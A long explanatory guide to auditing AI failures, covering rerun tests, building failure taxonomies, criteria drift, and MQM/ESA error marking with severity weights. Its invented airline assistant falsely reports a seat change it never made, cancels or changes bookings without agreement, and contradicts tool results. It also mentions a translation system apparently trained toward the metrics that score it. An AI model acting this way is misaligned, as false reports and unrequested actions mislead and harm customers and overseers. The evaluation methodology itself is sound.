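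A successful rerun after an edit doesn't prove the explanation, because the run might have succeeded the second time without the edit. If unedited reruns succeeded 30% of the time, at least two out of three would succeed by luck in 22% of tests. Ma and colleagues' data suggest that luck played a smaller part here. When they repeated 57 Who&When tasks from the beginning, only five succeeded, and at that rate at least two out of three would succeed in about 2% of tests. Rerunning from the same point without the edit would check this directly.

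For the airline, a tester could restore the conversation to the end of step 2, then run it 20 times with the correct rule inserted at step 3 and 20 times unchanged. A second model would have to play the customer. If 18 of the edited runs and 5 of the unedited runs succeeded, the edit would have raised the success rate by 65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35 to 81. If 18 of the unedited runs also succeeded, the original failure was due to chance, and fixing step 3 would change little.

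Even a well-controlled test shows only that the edit is enough to make the run succeed. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failure. In the airline conversation, a program that displayed the refund amount before any cancellation would also have saved the customer's $320, even though the false rule came earlier. The later repair may be better for a developer because it would catch wrong refund promises from any source.

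*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without writing a correction for it. The method has the same model choose again at that step, continues the run many times, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. Redrawing an early, harmless step also redraws everything after it, including the step that mattered, so the early step can appear to have an effect. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still makes a measurable difference, which is the last point at which the run could be saved. This can differ from the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. The method also tends to identify a decision rather than the action that carries it out. When an assistant decides to issue an improper refund and then issues it, the decision is the step to examine.

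Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. With both mistakes left in place, the failure rate is 100%. Redrawing either step lowers it to 30%, a reduction of 70 percentage points. Redrawing both lowers it to 9%, a reduction of 91 points, which is less than the 140 points the two separate reductions add up to. To divide the 91 points between the steps, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed. Fixing step A reduces the failure rate by 70 points if it is fixed first and 21 if it is fixed second, an average of 45.5. Step B has the same average, so the two add up to 91. In a simulation with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points. So far, Shah has validated the method only on simulations with known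 causes, and the method doesn't cover real tools that send money or messages.

Reruns also depend on restoring the original situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Runs restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the restored runs only with one another would have missed this problem. The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final scores never differed, so the effect on real diagnoses is unknown.

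### The model's own explanation

Many transcripts include the model's visible reasoning, which is useful evidence of why an error happened but not necessarily the explanation. Suppose the airline's assistant had written "the standard refund window is seven days" just before step 3. That sentence was part of the text from which the model produced its reply, and it suggests that the model was not relying on the passage it had just retrieved.

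It isn't proof, because the model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answers, and the reasoning may not describe the process behind the reply. The model might have given the seven-day rule without writing that sentence first. What a model says about its errors also depends on how they are presented. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. So when a model doesn't correct itself, a reviewer can't conclude that it was unable to recognise the error.

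A tester can check the stated reason like any other suspected cause, by editing the sentence about seven days so that it states the 24-hour limit, leaving everything before it unchanged, and rerunning the reply. If the assistant still promises a refund, that sentence did not cause the error.

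## Turning notes into failure categories

A reviewer who has read 100 transcripts may have 60 notes, all worded differently. Before counting anything, the reviewer has to decide which notes describe the same kind of failure. In grounded theory, researchers do this after open coding by comparing each new note with earlier ones and with the categories formed so far (constant comparison). They then work out how the categories relate and group them under broader headings (axial coding). Auditors who want other people to use the categories also define each one, with examples of cases that belong and cases that don't, and then relabel the data to test the definitions.

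### Eight notes from the airline

Suppose a reviewer of the invented airline's assistant has written these notes:

1. Quoted $40 for a second bag without looking up the fee. The customer agreed, and the booking system charged $75.
2. Said a three-day-old basic economy ticket was refundable. The policy search had returned the 24-hour limit.
3. Promised a refund of $320 after the booking system had returned $0.
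4. Cancelled a booking when the customer had only asked what cancelling would cost.
5. Offered an upgrade for $55. The flight search had returned $85.
6. Moved both flights of a return trip. The customer had asked to move only the outbound one.
7. Said name changes were free without searching the policy, which sets a fee of $50.
8. Told the customer that a seat change was complete. The transcript contains no seat change.

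Grouping these notes by how the assistant went wrong separates errors that grouping by topic would combine. Notes 1 and 5 both describe a wrong price, but the assistant had the right figure in note 5 and no figure at all in note 1. Note 5 belongs with notes 2 and 3, where the assistant also contradicted information it had received. Note 1 belongs with note 7, because in both the assistant answered without checking. In notes 4 and 6, it did something the customer hadn't asked for. Note 8 fits none of these groups, so it starts its own.

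Axial coding sorts these four groups into broader categories. Three concern false statements to the customer, and the fourth concerns unauthorised actions. The reviewer also looks for links between groups. Notes 2 and 3, for example, come from the refund conversation described earlier, where a false statement led the customer to authorise a harmful change.

The reviewer then writes definitions and goes back to the transcripts with them. Suppose the first definition of an unauthorised action is "the assistant makes a change that the customer did not request". Note 1 exposes a gap, because the customer did request the bag, but at $40. The reviewer adds the price to the definition, and note 1 now belongs to two categories:

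| Category | Definition | Belongs | Does not belong | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted a result | States something that conflicts with a tool result already in the transcript | Says $55 after the search returned $85 | Quotes a fee before any lookup | 2, 3, 5 |
| Stated without checking | States a false price or rule that it could have looked up but didn't | Says name changes are free without searching the policy | Misreports a policy passage it has retrieved | 1, 7 |
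| Claimed an action it had not taken | Reports a change that it never attempted | Confirms a seat change with no matching tool call | Attempts the change, gets an error and reports success, which contradicts a result | 8 |
| Acted without agreement | Makes a change that the customer has not agreed to, or charges a price the customer has not agreed to | Moves both flights when asked to move one | Makes a change that the customer agreed to and later regrets | 1, 4, 6 |

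The cases that don't belong are the most useful part of the table, since each shows where the category ends and a neighbouring one begins. New borderline cases will also come up. For example, the assistant will eventually guess a bag fee correctly without looking it up, and the team will have to decide whether that is a failure. If it is, the reviewer will need to reread the earlier transcripts, not just the notes, because a reviewer looking for wrong prices would have had no reason to note a correct one.

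### From 1,000 errors to a taxonomy

With more data, the first round of coding can produce far too many labels. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, studied why models that accept images often answer worse when a question is given as an image of text rather than as text. GPT-5.2 did the open coding, describing each of 1,000 randomly sampled errors and either reusing an existing label or proposing a new one. This produced 415 labels, about one for every 2.4 errors.

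GPT-5.2 then compared further errors with the existing labels and proposed additions, mergers and rewordings, and a person approved or rejected each change. This phase ended when 50 errors in a row had required no new label. By the 3/*n* rule, unseen kinds could still make up almost 6% of errors. Finally, a human expert used axial coding to produce main categories such as calculation errors, format errors and factual recall errors. When annotators applied the finished taxonomy independently, kappa was between 0.57 and 0.69.

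Sun and colleagues also dropped most labels that occurred only once and moved those errors to a miscellaneous category. This makes a taxonomy easier to use, but auditors should count the labels that occurred once before merging them, because the Good-Turing estimate depends on that count.

### Symptoms and causes

All four airline categories describe symptoms, which a reviewer can point to in the transcript. A category such as "relied on refund rules from its training data" would describe a cause, which a transcript alone rarely establishes. Symptom categories are therefore easier to apply consistently, but they may not show what to fix.

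How useful failure categories are depends on how finely they divide the failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors by AgentVerse, a system in which a language model recruits a team of agents, and used only three categories: wrong answers, format errors and others. On a set of maths problems, 57% of the errors were format errors, in which the system never produced a final answer because some message broke the required format. The recruiting step is one place to look for the cause, since the model must list a set number of agents there in a fixed layout. The other 43% were wrong answers, a category that gives no information beyond the score.

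The categories in Sun and colleagues' study also described symptoms, and the cause became clear only when the researchers compared them across conditions. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors when the question was text and 16.7% when it was an image. Format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while reasoning errors and errors of factual recall hardly changed. Answers to image questions were also much shorter. On school maths problems, one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, skipped the working when the question was an image, and its average answer fell from 617 characters to 32. A team that took "calculation error" for a cause might have trained the models on arithmetic and left the skipped working unaddressed.

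Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training the model on its own written-out solutions to text questions, each paired with an image of the question. Its accuracy on image questions rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. Its accuracy on text questions rose only from 93.6% to 94.1%, so the training hadn't simply made the model better at maths.

An audit can use symptoms as its categories and record suspected causes in a separate field, marked as untested until someone has rerun the case. The best symptom categories also narrow down the possible causes. For example, "contradicted a result" and "stated without checking" are both visible in the transcript. Requiring a lookup before the assistant quotes a price might fix the second, but it wouldn't help with the first, because the assistant already had the result.

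### One label or several

Note 1 fits two categories, and the auditors must decide whether to give it both labels. If each failure gets only one label, the shares add up to 100% and each failure goes to one team for repair. Reviewers then need a rule for choosing the label, such as going by the earliest problem or the most harmful one. Note 1 would count as an unchecked statement under the first rule and probably as a charge without agreement under the second. The order in which reviewers consider the categories can also affect the choice.

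Allowing several labels per transcript avoids having to choose just one, and long transcripts often need several. Pitre and colleagues allowed more than one label for each of their 3,211 failed group debates. By their published counts, the average debate had labels from 3.3 of the six broad categories. In 78.6% of the debates, the group both settled on an answer in a flawed way and failed to recover from an error, so a single label would have missed at least one of these problems.

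However, counts are easy to misread when a transcript can have several labels. Premature consensus, where agents agree before anyone has checked the answer, appeared in 59.6% of the failed debates, but eliminating it wouldn't fix all of those debates, because most had other problems too. If reviewers can separate the individual failures in a transcript, they can give each failure one label and report how many failures and how many transcripts have each label.

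### How MAST was built

The best-known taxonomy of this kind is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It covers systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task, such as writing a program. Six experts analysed 150 transcripts using grounded theory, each spending more than 20 hours on the work.

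Three experts tested the draft categories in three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled five new transcripts, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between the experts. The final taxonomy has 14 categories in three groups. The first group covers faults in the system's design, such as an agent repeating steps it has already completed. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one agent withholding information that another needs. The third covers task verification, such as when no agent properly checks the result.

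They then had OpenAI's o1 label 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems. The model marked each of the 14 categories as present or absent, so a transcript could have several labels or none. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* provides public labels in this form for 1,242 transcripts. o1's agreement with the experts' labels had a kappa of 0.77 when its prompt included worked examples and 0.58 when it didn't. The definitions evidently left out much of what the experts meant by their categories, which the examples supplied.

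The 0.88 is high, but it rests on 15 transcripts. With 14 categories, each expert made 210 yes-or-no judgements, most of them probably "no". A category that occurs in 5% of transcripts has a 46% chance of appearing in none of the 15, and in that case the experts agreed only that it was absent. They tested the final wording on even fewer transcripts, since they were still revising definitions between rounds.

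The experts also reached this agreement after three rounds of discussion, which gave them a shared understanding of each category that they may not have fully written down. Their kappa therefore shows that people who developed the definitions together can apply them consistently. To test whether the written definitions are sufficient, Cemri and colleagues would have needed new reviewers who had only the text.

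The paper also reports a kappa of 0.79 on two systems and two benchmarks that were not used to develop the taxonomy. It introduces this figure as a test of the automated annotator but also calls it inter-annotator agreement, its term for agreement between the experts. Agreement between o1 and people would be evidence that the automated labels remain accurate on new material, while agreement among people would be evidence that the definitions still work there. Because the wording allows both readings, 0.79 is weak support for either claim.

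### Borrowing categories and testing their coverage

An audit team can also adopt a published taxonomy such as MAST instead of building its own. This saves weeks of work and lets the team compare its results with other audits. But reviewers may force failures into categories that don't fit, or stop noticing failures the taxonomy leaves out.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows both the convenience and the risk. It applied MAST to three failures by groups of agents that had to estimate probabilities. Two fitted well, including one in which later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking that the earlier agents had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents converged on a midpoint, which the paper said "does not map cleanly to a single MAST entry". It chose category 2.4 as the closest match and described it as agents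 holding different interpretations of the same target, but category 2.4 in MAST is the withholding of information. One misreading is weak evidence, but agreement among a taxonomy's own developers can't reveal errors of this kind.

Pitre and colleagues fixed six broad categories in advance and drew the detailed ones from the data. A language model summarised each failed debate and proposed three to eight short tags for what had gone wrong. Tags that fitted no existing category went into a separate pool, where a program clustered them and a second model looked for new categories among the clusters. Categories with more than 600 distinct tags were split. People removed redundant labels and clarified others.

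Because models had done most of this work, Pitre and colleagues checked whether the taxonomy covered what people would notice unprompted. They drew 200 failed debates at random, and three annotators described what had gone wrong in each without having seen the categories. The researchers then mapped the descriptions to the taxonomy. It had a detailed category for 93.4% of the errors people had described and at least a broad one for 98.1%.

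Next, the annotators saw the taxonomy and assigned every label they thought applied. Their Jaccard agreement (the number of labels two annotators shared divided by the number that at least one of them used) was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. The automatic labels agreed well with the final human ones, with F1 scores of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. F1 penalises both wrong and missed labels and has a maximum of 1.

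This tests coverage better than asking reviewers whether a list looks complete, because the annotators could not take their ideas from the list. However, the researchers who mapped the descriptions had built the taxonomy, and a sympathetic reader can fit almost any description into a category. The debates also came from the same tasks and models as the taxonomy, so the result is little evidence of how well the taxonomy covers failures in other kinds of agent.

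High coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories, since a single category called "something went wrong" would cover every failure. Recovery failure, one of the six broad categories, applied to 94.9% of the failed debates. It means that the group failed to detect or repair an error, or to keep the better answer, which describes almost any debate that ends with a wrong answer. The 93.4% for detailed categories is therefore more meaningful.

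Auditors can run a small version of this test before adopting a published taxonomy. They write free-form notes on about 30 transcripts, then try to sort the notes into the taxonomy's categories, with "none of these" as an option. If many notes fall under "none of these", the team needs to extend the taxonomy or create its own.

### Standards that change during grading

As reviewers revise the categories, their idea of a good answer changes too. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

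The researchers watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks automated checks that match those marks. The researchers provided a task in which a model had to list up to three well-known people or other entities mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

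Two participants, for instance, had marked outputs as bad unless every entity was a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included other kinds of words, both wanted to relax the rule to most entities. A rule against hashtags also turned out to be ambiguous. One participant thought that "#Nike" in a tweet should keep Nike off the list, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol, and this difference became clear only when they saw such outputs. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

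Several participants went back to change earlier grades. Another twice marked an output as bad, even though they did not think it was, to stay consistent with their previous grades. A reviewer's labels can therefore be consistent even when the reviewer no longer agrees with the standard behind them.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would stop changing if people graded for longer than the 40 minutes available, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs will keep coming. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep testing what a rule means. Their study of nine people, each in one short session, can't settle the question, but it does show that a team can't count on writing complete standards before reading any outputs.

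Early labels are therefore provisional. Suppose the airline's reviewer counts every unchecked price as a failure in the first 50 conversations and finds 12. The reviewer then decides that correct guesses are harmless and finds 6 failures in the next 50. If half of the unchecked prices were correct guesses all along, the assistant hasn't changed, even though the measured rate fell from 24% to 12%. The combined figure of 18% isn't the failure rate under either definition. To get a usable rate, the reviewer has to relabel the first 50 under the final definition. Recording which definition each label used makes it easy to find the labels that need redoing. For a figure that others will rely on, settling the definitions and then labeling a fresh random sample is safer still.

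### Better standards or lower ones

Some drift comes from learning, as when the outputs showed participants that the hashtag rule was ambiguous. The change from "all proper nouns" to "most" is more worrying, because participants may have relaxed the rule only because the model kept breaking it.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for judging a model's advice. The participants and five language models wrote a first set of criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to it after seeing three answers.

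The criteria drifted as Shankar and colleagues had described, and the outputs influenced the direction. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the advice was easy to understand before they saw any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 in the first round to 0.6 new or revised ones in the second. Some additions were clearly improvements, such as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. But experts, ordinary users and models also converged on features that the answers happened to contain, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, meaning that people fit their standards to the few outputs they saw. Their design can't fully separate the two, or rule out that people would have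 thought of new criteria on a second attempt anyway.

The models were more prone to the problem than the people were. They tended to turn whatever an answer contained into a requirement, and they didn't add criteria for what was missing or wrong, as the people did. In one maths task, a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step, while a model added a criterion in favour of breaking down the next steps one by one. These were models from 2024 with minimal instructions, so current ones may do better. Still, a team that shows a model the outputs before asking it for criteria risks getting a description of what the system already does.

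A short list of requirements, written before anyone reads a transcript, lets reviewers check whether their standards have changed. The airline's policy expert might write that the price quoted must equal the price charged. The reviewers could later accept differences of up to $5, but they would have to justify the change by what customers need, not by how often the assistant gets the price slightly wrong.

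## Marking errors in the text and weighing their severity

Counting failures by category gives every case in a category the same weight. In the airline's "contradicted a result" category, one customer hears that an $85 upgrade costs $55, while another gives up a $320 ticket for a refund that will never come. Auditors therefore rate severity separately from type. They can also ask reviewers to mark the exact words at fault, which lets others see what a reviewer objected to and lets reviewers record several errors of different severity in one answer. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from machine translation.

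### How MQM works

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018, is a list of translation error types from which each team picks what it needs. The usual scoring formula comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's version of MQM, a reviewer sees the source text beside the translation, divided into segments of one or more sentences. The reviewer highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity.

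| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Content that is mistranslated, omitted, added or left untranslated |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Terms that are non-standard, wrong for the context or inconsistent |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong formats for dates, names, currencies, addresses and the like |

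Further labels cover other problems, errors in the source, and "non-translation", meaning a segment too garbled for the reviewer to separate its errors.

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but wouldn't mislead anyone. Reviewers use a neutral mark to note a preference, and it carries no penalty. Many versions of MQM add a critical level, which Freitag and colleagues dropped because its definition often depends on what the translation is for.

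A major error adds 5 penalty points and a minor one adds 1. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, because they leave the meaning intact and a program can easily fix them. Non-translation adds 25. Reviewers mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score.

Suppose the airline machine-translates this German notice:

> Ihr Flug wurde auf Dienstag, den 3. März, verschoben. Bitte kommen Sie spätestens zwei Stunden vor Abflug zum Schalter.

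It means that the flight has moved to Tuesday, 3 March, and that the customer should come to the desk at least two hours before departure. The system produces:

> Your flight has been moved to Thursday, 3 March . Please come at the latest two hours before departure to the desk.

| Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
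| The space before the first full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| "at the latest two hours before departure to the desk" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

A second reviewer might accept the word order and give the segment 5.1. A third might call "Thursday" a minor error because the date is right, and give it 2.1. The segment's score is the average of the three, about 4.4, and a system's score is the average over its segments. Rating the severity of "Thursday" differently lowered a reviewer's total by 4 points, whereas accepting the word order lowered it by 1.

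### Professionals, crowd workers and automatic metrics

Freitag and colleagues used this method to rejudge translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual conference with a competition for translation systems. They took ten translations of each of two test sets, with 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments. Some of the ten were by people, and the reviewers didn't know which. Three professional translators marked each segment with the whole document in view. The new ranking differed sharply from WMT's original one:

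| Languages | Translation | Original rank | MQM rank | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| English–German | Human P | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| English–German | OPPO | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Chinese–English | Human B | 9 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Chinese–English | VolcTrans | 1 | 3 | 5.03 |
| Chinese–English | DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 5.48 |

The original Chinese–English ranks are out of nine and the others out of ten. Under MQM, every human translation ranked above every machine translation in both language pairs. Human P was a deliberately free paraphrase and originally ranked last, which suggests that the first reviewers favoured literal translations.

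WMT's original Chinese–English reviewers were crowd workers who compared each output with a human translation rather than with the source, so they differed from the professionals in method as well as skill. A second comparison in the study isolates expertise better, because crowd workers and professionals used the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals again ranked all the human translations first, while the crowd workers ranked the two Chinese–English human translations second and seventh. The professionals' 0-to-6 scores produced much the same system ranking as MQM, so expertise probably accounts for more of the change than error marking does. Some of the difference between the two groups may also be noise, because each segment had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd.

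Almost all the automatic metrics matched the MQM ranking of machine systems better than WMT's human scores did. But MQM ranked the human translations above the machine ones, and the metrics did not. Including the human translations lowered the average rank correlation between the metrics and MQM (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) from 0.64 to 0.12 for English–German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese–English.

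The categories also showed where the systems were weak. Machine translations into German lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as human ones did, but they lost fewer to added content. Among the best systems for German, Tohoku's was the most accurate but only average in fluency, and eTranslation's was very fluent but less accurate.

### Error Span Annotation

MQM is expensive because it needs trained specialists. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper method, usually called ESA. Reviewers mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible.

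The overall score avoids two problems with adding up penalty points. A text twice as long with the same error rate gets twice the penalty, although it is no worse to read. One mistake can also require several marks. In a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension", the system chose a verb that means entering data, which made the auxiliary wrong too. The reviewer marked both places but still gave the sentence 70 out of 100.

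In a trial on 13 English–German translations, reviewers typically took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so a segment cost about a third as much with ESA. Both methods ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, more careful MQM evaluation by WMT. ESA's overall scores matched that order better than totals calculated from its error marks.

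ESA saves effort by leaving out error categories. It is a good choice for deciding which of two systems to use, but a team that wants to know what to repair would still have to sort the marked errors into types.

### What a single pass misses

The trial's MQM reviewers marked an average of 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's reviewers had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Both groups were professionals using MQM, though with different software, so a low error count may be due more to the reviewers than to the system.

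Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) measured how much a second review adds in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Professional translators reviewed finished annotations without being told whose they were, and could delete, change or add marks.

| Second pass over | Languages | Marks deleted | Marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own marks | Chinese–English | 11% | 30% |
| The reviewer's own marks | English–German | 10% | 41% |
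| Another reviewer's marks | Chinese–English | 25% | 59% |
| Another reviewer's marks | English–German | 21% | 55% |

The percentages are relative to the number of first-pass marks. When reviewers checked their own work, the first pass contained only about 75% of the errors on the final Chinese–English list and 69% of those on the German one. The true shares are lower if both passes missed some of the same errors.

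Second passes also made reviewers more consistent with each other. For English–German, agreement between two reviewers on how a pair of translations compared rose from 57% after one pass each to 66% after two. But a reviewer may trust existing marks too much. When the researchers marked random words as major errors, reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One reviewer left 79% of them unchanged.

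People also find more errors when they are better qualified and have more time. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups judge eight English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 round. One group used ESA. In the other, 13 professional translators used a new protocol called RATE, which has ten main error types and five severity levels.

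| Reviewers | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

Most of the increase appeared between the two groups that used ESA, so the annotators and the time they took mattered more than the protocol. The study had no independent list of true errors to check the extra marks against, so some of them may be matters of taste.

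Reviewers can save time by judging several translations of the same text side by side. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators judged ten English–Japanese translations, one to four at a time. With three at a time, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the gap between two reviewers' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. The number of errors marked per segment also fell, from 1.9 to 1.5. If the reviewers missed real errors, the side-by-side view is better for ranking systems than for finding errors. WMT (2026) announced that it would collect its 2026 annotations this way.

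### Separating strong systems

Human reviewers can still tell strong translation systems apart. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported human scores for 16 language pairs, using ESA for 14 and MQM for two. In 12 of the 16, one translation scored higher than all the others by a statistically significant margin. English–Italian was one of the exceptions, with four systems tied at around 79 out of 100. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them.

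The human scores also corrected the automatic ones. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair, though reviewers usually ranked it lower. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers had used similar metrics as a training signal.

Reviewers who work more carefully can separate systems more finely. Popov and colleagues computed MQM-style totals from each set of annotations. WMT's annotations divided the eight English–Russian translations into four distinguishable groups, the in-house annotations divided them into five, and the professional translators' annotations separated all eight.

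Marking and weighing errors gets harder as systems improve, because minor errors increasingly decide the ranking. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that reviewers also agree least on minor errors. On a scale where 1 means that two reviewers marked overlapping words for every error, the professionals in one WMT data set scored 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones.

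A mistake that reviewers make repeatedly can also produce a significant difference between two systems. After WMT25, a researcher rechecked the English–Serbian annotations. Reviewers had marked every word of some segments as an error, apparently because the text was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. They had given these segments anything from 10 to 90 points. They had also left some non-existent words unmarked. At least two systems may have scored too low as a result.

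### Errors that can injure

Severity matters more in medicine, where a wrong sentence can harm a patient, but researchers have rarely measured it. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety.

One approach is to rate each document as a whole. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports average patient-safety ratings of 4.06 out of 5 for model-written notes and 4.50 for physicians' notes. These averages show that the model's notes were rated less safe, but not which sentences were dangerous or why.

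In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check, sentence by sentence, the notes a model wrote from consultation transcripts. The notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. The clinicians looked for sentences in the notes that the transcript didn't support, and for relevant sentences in the transcript that the notes left out. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

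| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of errors) |

An invented sentence was 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be a major error, but omissions were so much more common that they still made up 77% of the major errors. A team would concentrate on inventions if it looked only at the share of major errors in each type, and would underrate them if it looked only at totals. By count, a note contained about nine times as many omissions as inventions. The omission rate (3.45%) is only about twice the invention rate (1.47%) because the two rates have different denominators.

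Omissions are hard to mark in the output because the missing words aren't there. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check the transcript as well as the note. MQM lets reviewers highlight the missing passage in the source, and ESA has a tag for omissions. An airline reviewer would need a similar way to record that the assistant never mentioned a cancellation fee.

An error's type and its harm can be recorded on separate scales. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested models' advice on treating strokes, reported how often they invented or omitted content, and rated harm separately from 1 to 3. A group of cooperating agents invented content in 20.6% of cases, compared with 33.6% for a single model. The separate harm rating lets readers check whether fewer inventions also meant less harm.

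### Choosing the weights

A severity-weighted total depends on how many minor errors a major one is worth. Suppose reviewers check 100 answers from each of two versions of the airline's assistant. Version A makes 10 major and 60 minor errors, and version B makes 16 major and 20 minor errors.

| Points for a major error | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 100 | B |
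| 10 | 160 | 180 | A |

If versions A and B each make *M* major and *m* minor errors, they tie when a major error counts as much as (*m*ᴀ − *m*ʙ) / (*M*ʙ − *M*ᴀ) minor ones. Here that is 40/6, or about 6.7, so A scores better only if a major error counts for more than that.

The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking the systems consistently and telling them apart. That is a sensible criterion for a competition, but it doesn't measure how much a mistake harms the reader.

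In their data, raising the weight of a major error from 5 to 10 would have changed little. For Chinese–English, Tencent's system scored 5.19 and OPPO's 5.20. With the higher weight, the scores become 9.65 and 9.63, which reverses their order, but the published figures are too heavily rounded to confirm so small a difference. The other systems keep their order because they differed much more in major errors than in minor ones. The choice of weight matters most when one system makes fewer major errors and the other makes fewer minor ones, as in the airline example.

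Reporting the counts at each severity level lets readers choose their own weights. An airline that refunds every misquoted price can work out its costs from counts such as "10 major, 60 minor" and "16 major, 20 minor", while one that mainly worries about confusing customers can give minor errors more weight. If one version makes fewer errors at every level, it is better under any sensible weights, and no total is needed. Counts also keep rare, severe failures visible. In a total that uses MQM's weights, fixing 50 misplaced spaces offsets one major error, even one that sends a customer to the airport on the wrong day.

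A total is still useful when a team must rank many systems or choose between two like these. The team should then set the weights before seeing the results and check whether the winner changes under other reasonable weights.

Even with separate counts, reviewers must decide where minor errors end and major ones begin. Popov and colleagues used a five-level scale, and 27% of the errors fell on the middle level. They counted these as minor when converting to MQM, which gave an average of 1.74 major errors per segment and a total of 11.3 points. Counting them as major would have given 2.99 major errors and 16.3 points for the same annotations. The airline's reviewers could reduce this uncertainty by defining major errors by their consequences, for example that an error costs the customer money or makes them miss a flight, and by keeping examples of cases that fall just short.

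## Deciding whether the model or the test failed

Suppose the invented airline also runs its assistant through scripted test tasks. In one, a customer who bought a basic economy ticket three days ago asks for a refund. The task's designer worked from an outdated policy and set "refund $320" as the correct outcome. An assistant fails the task if it applies the current 24-hour limit and refuses, and passes if it wrongly pays the refund. Both scores are wrong, and a reviewer can correct them by reading the transcripts alongside the current policy.

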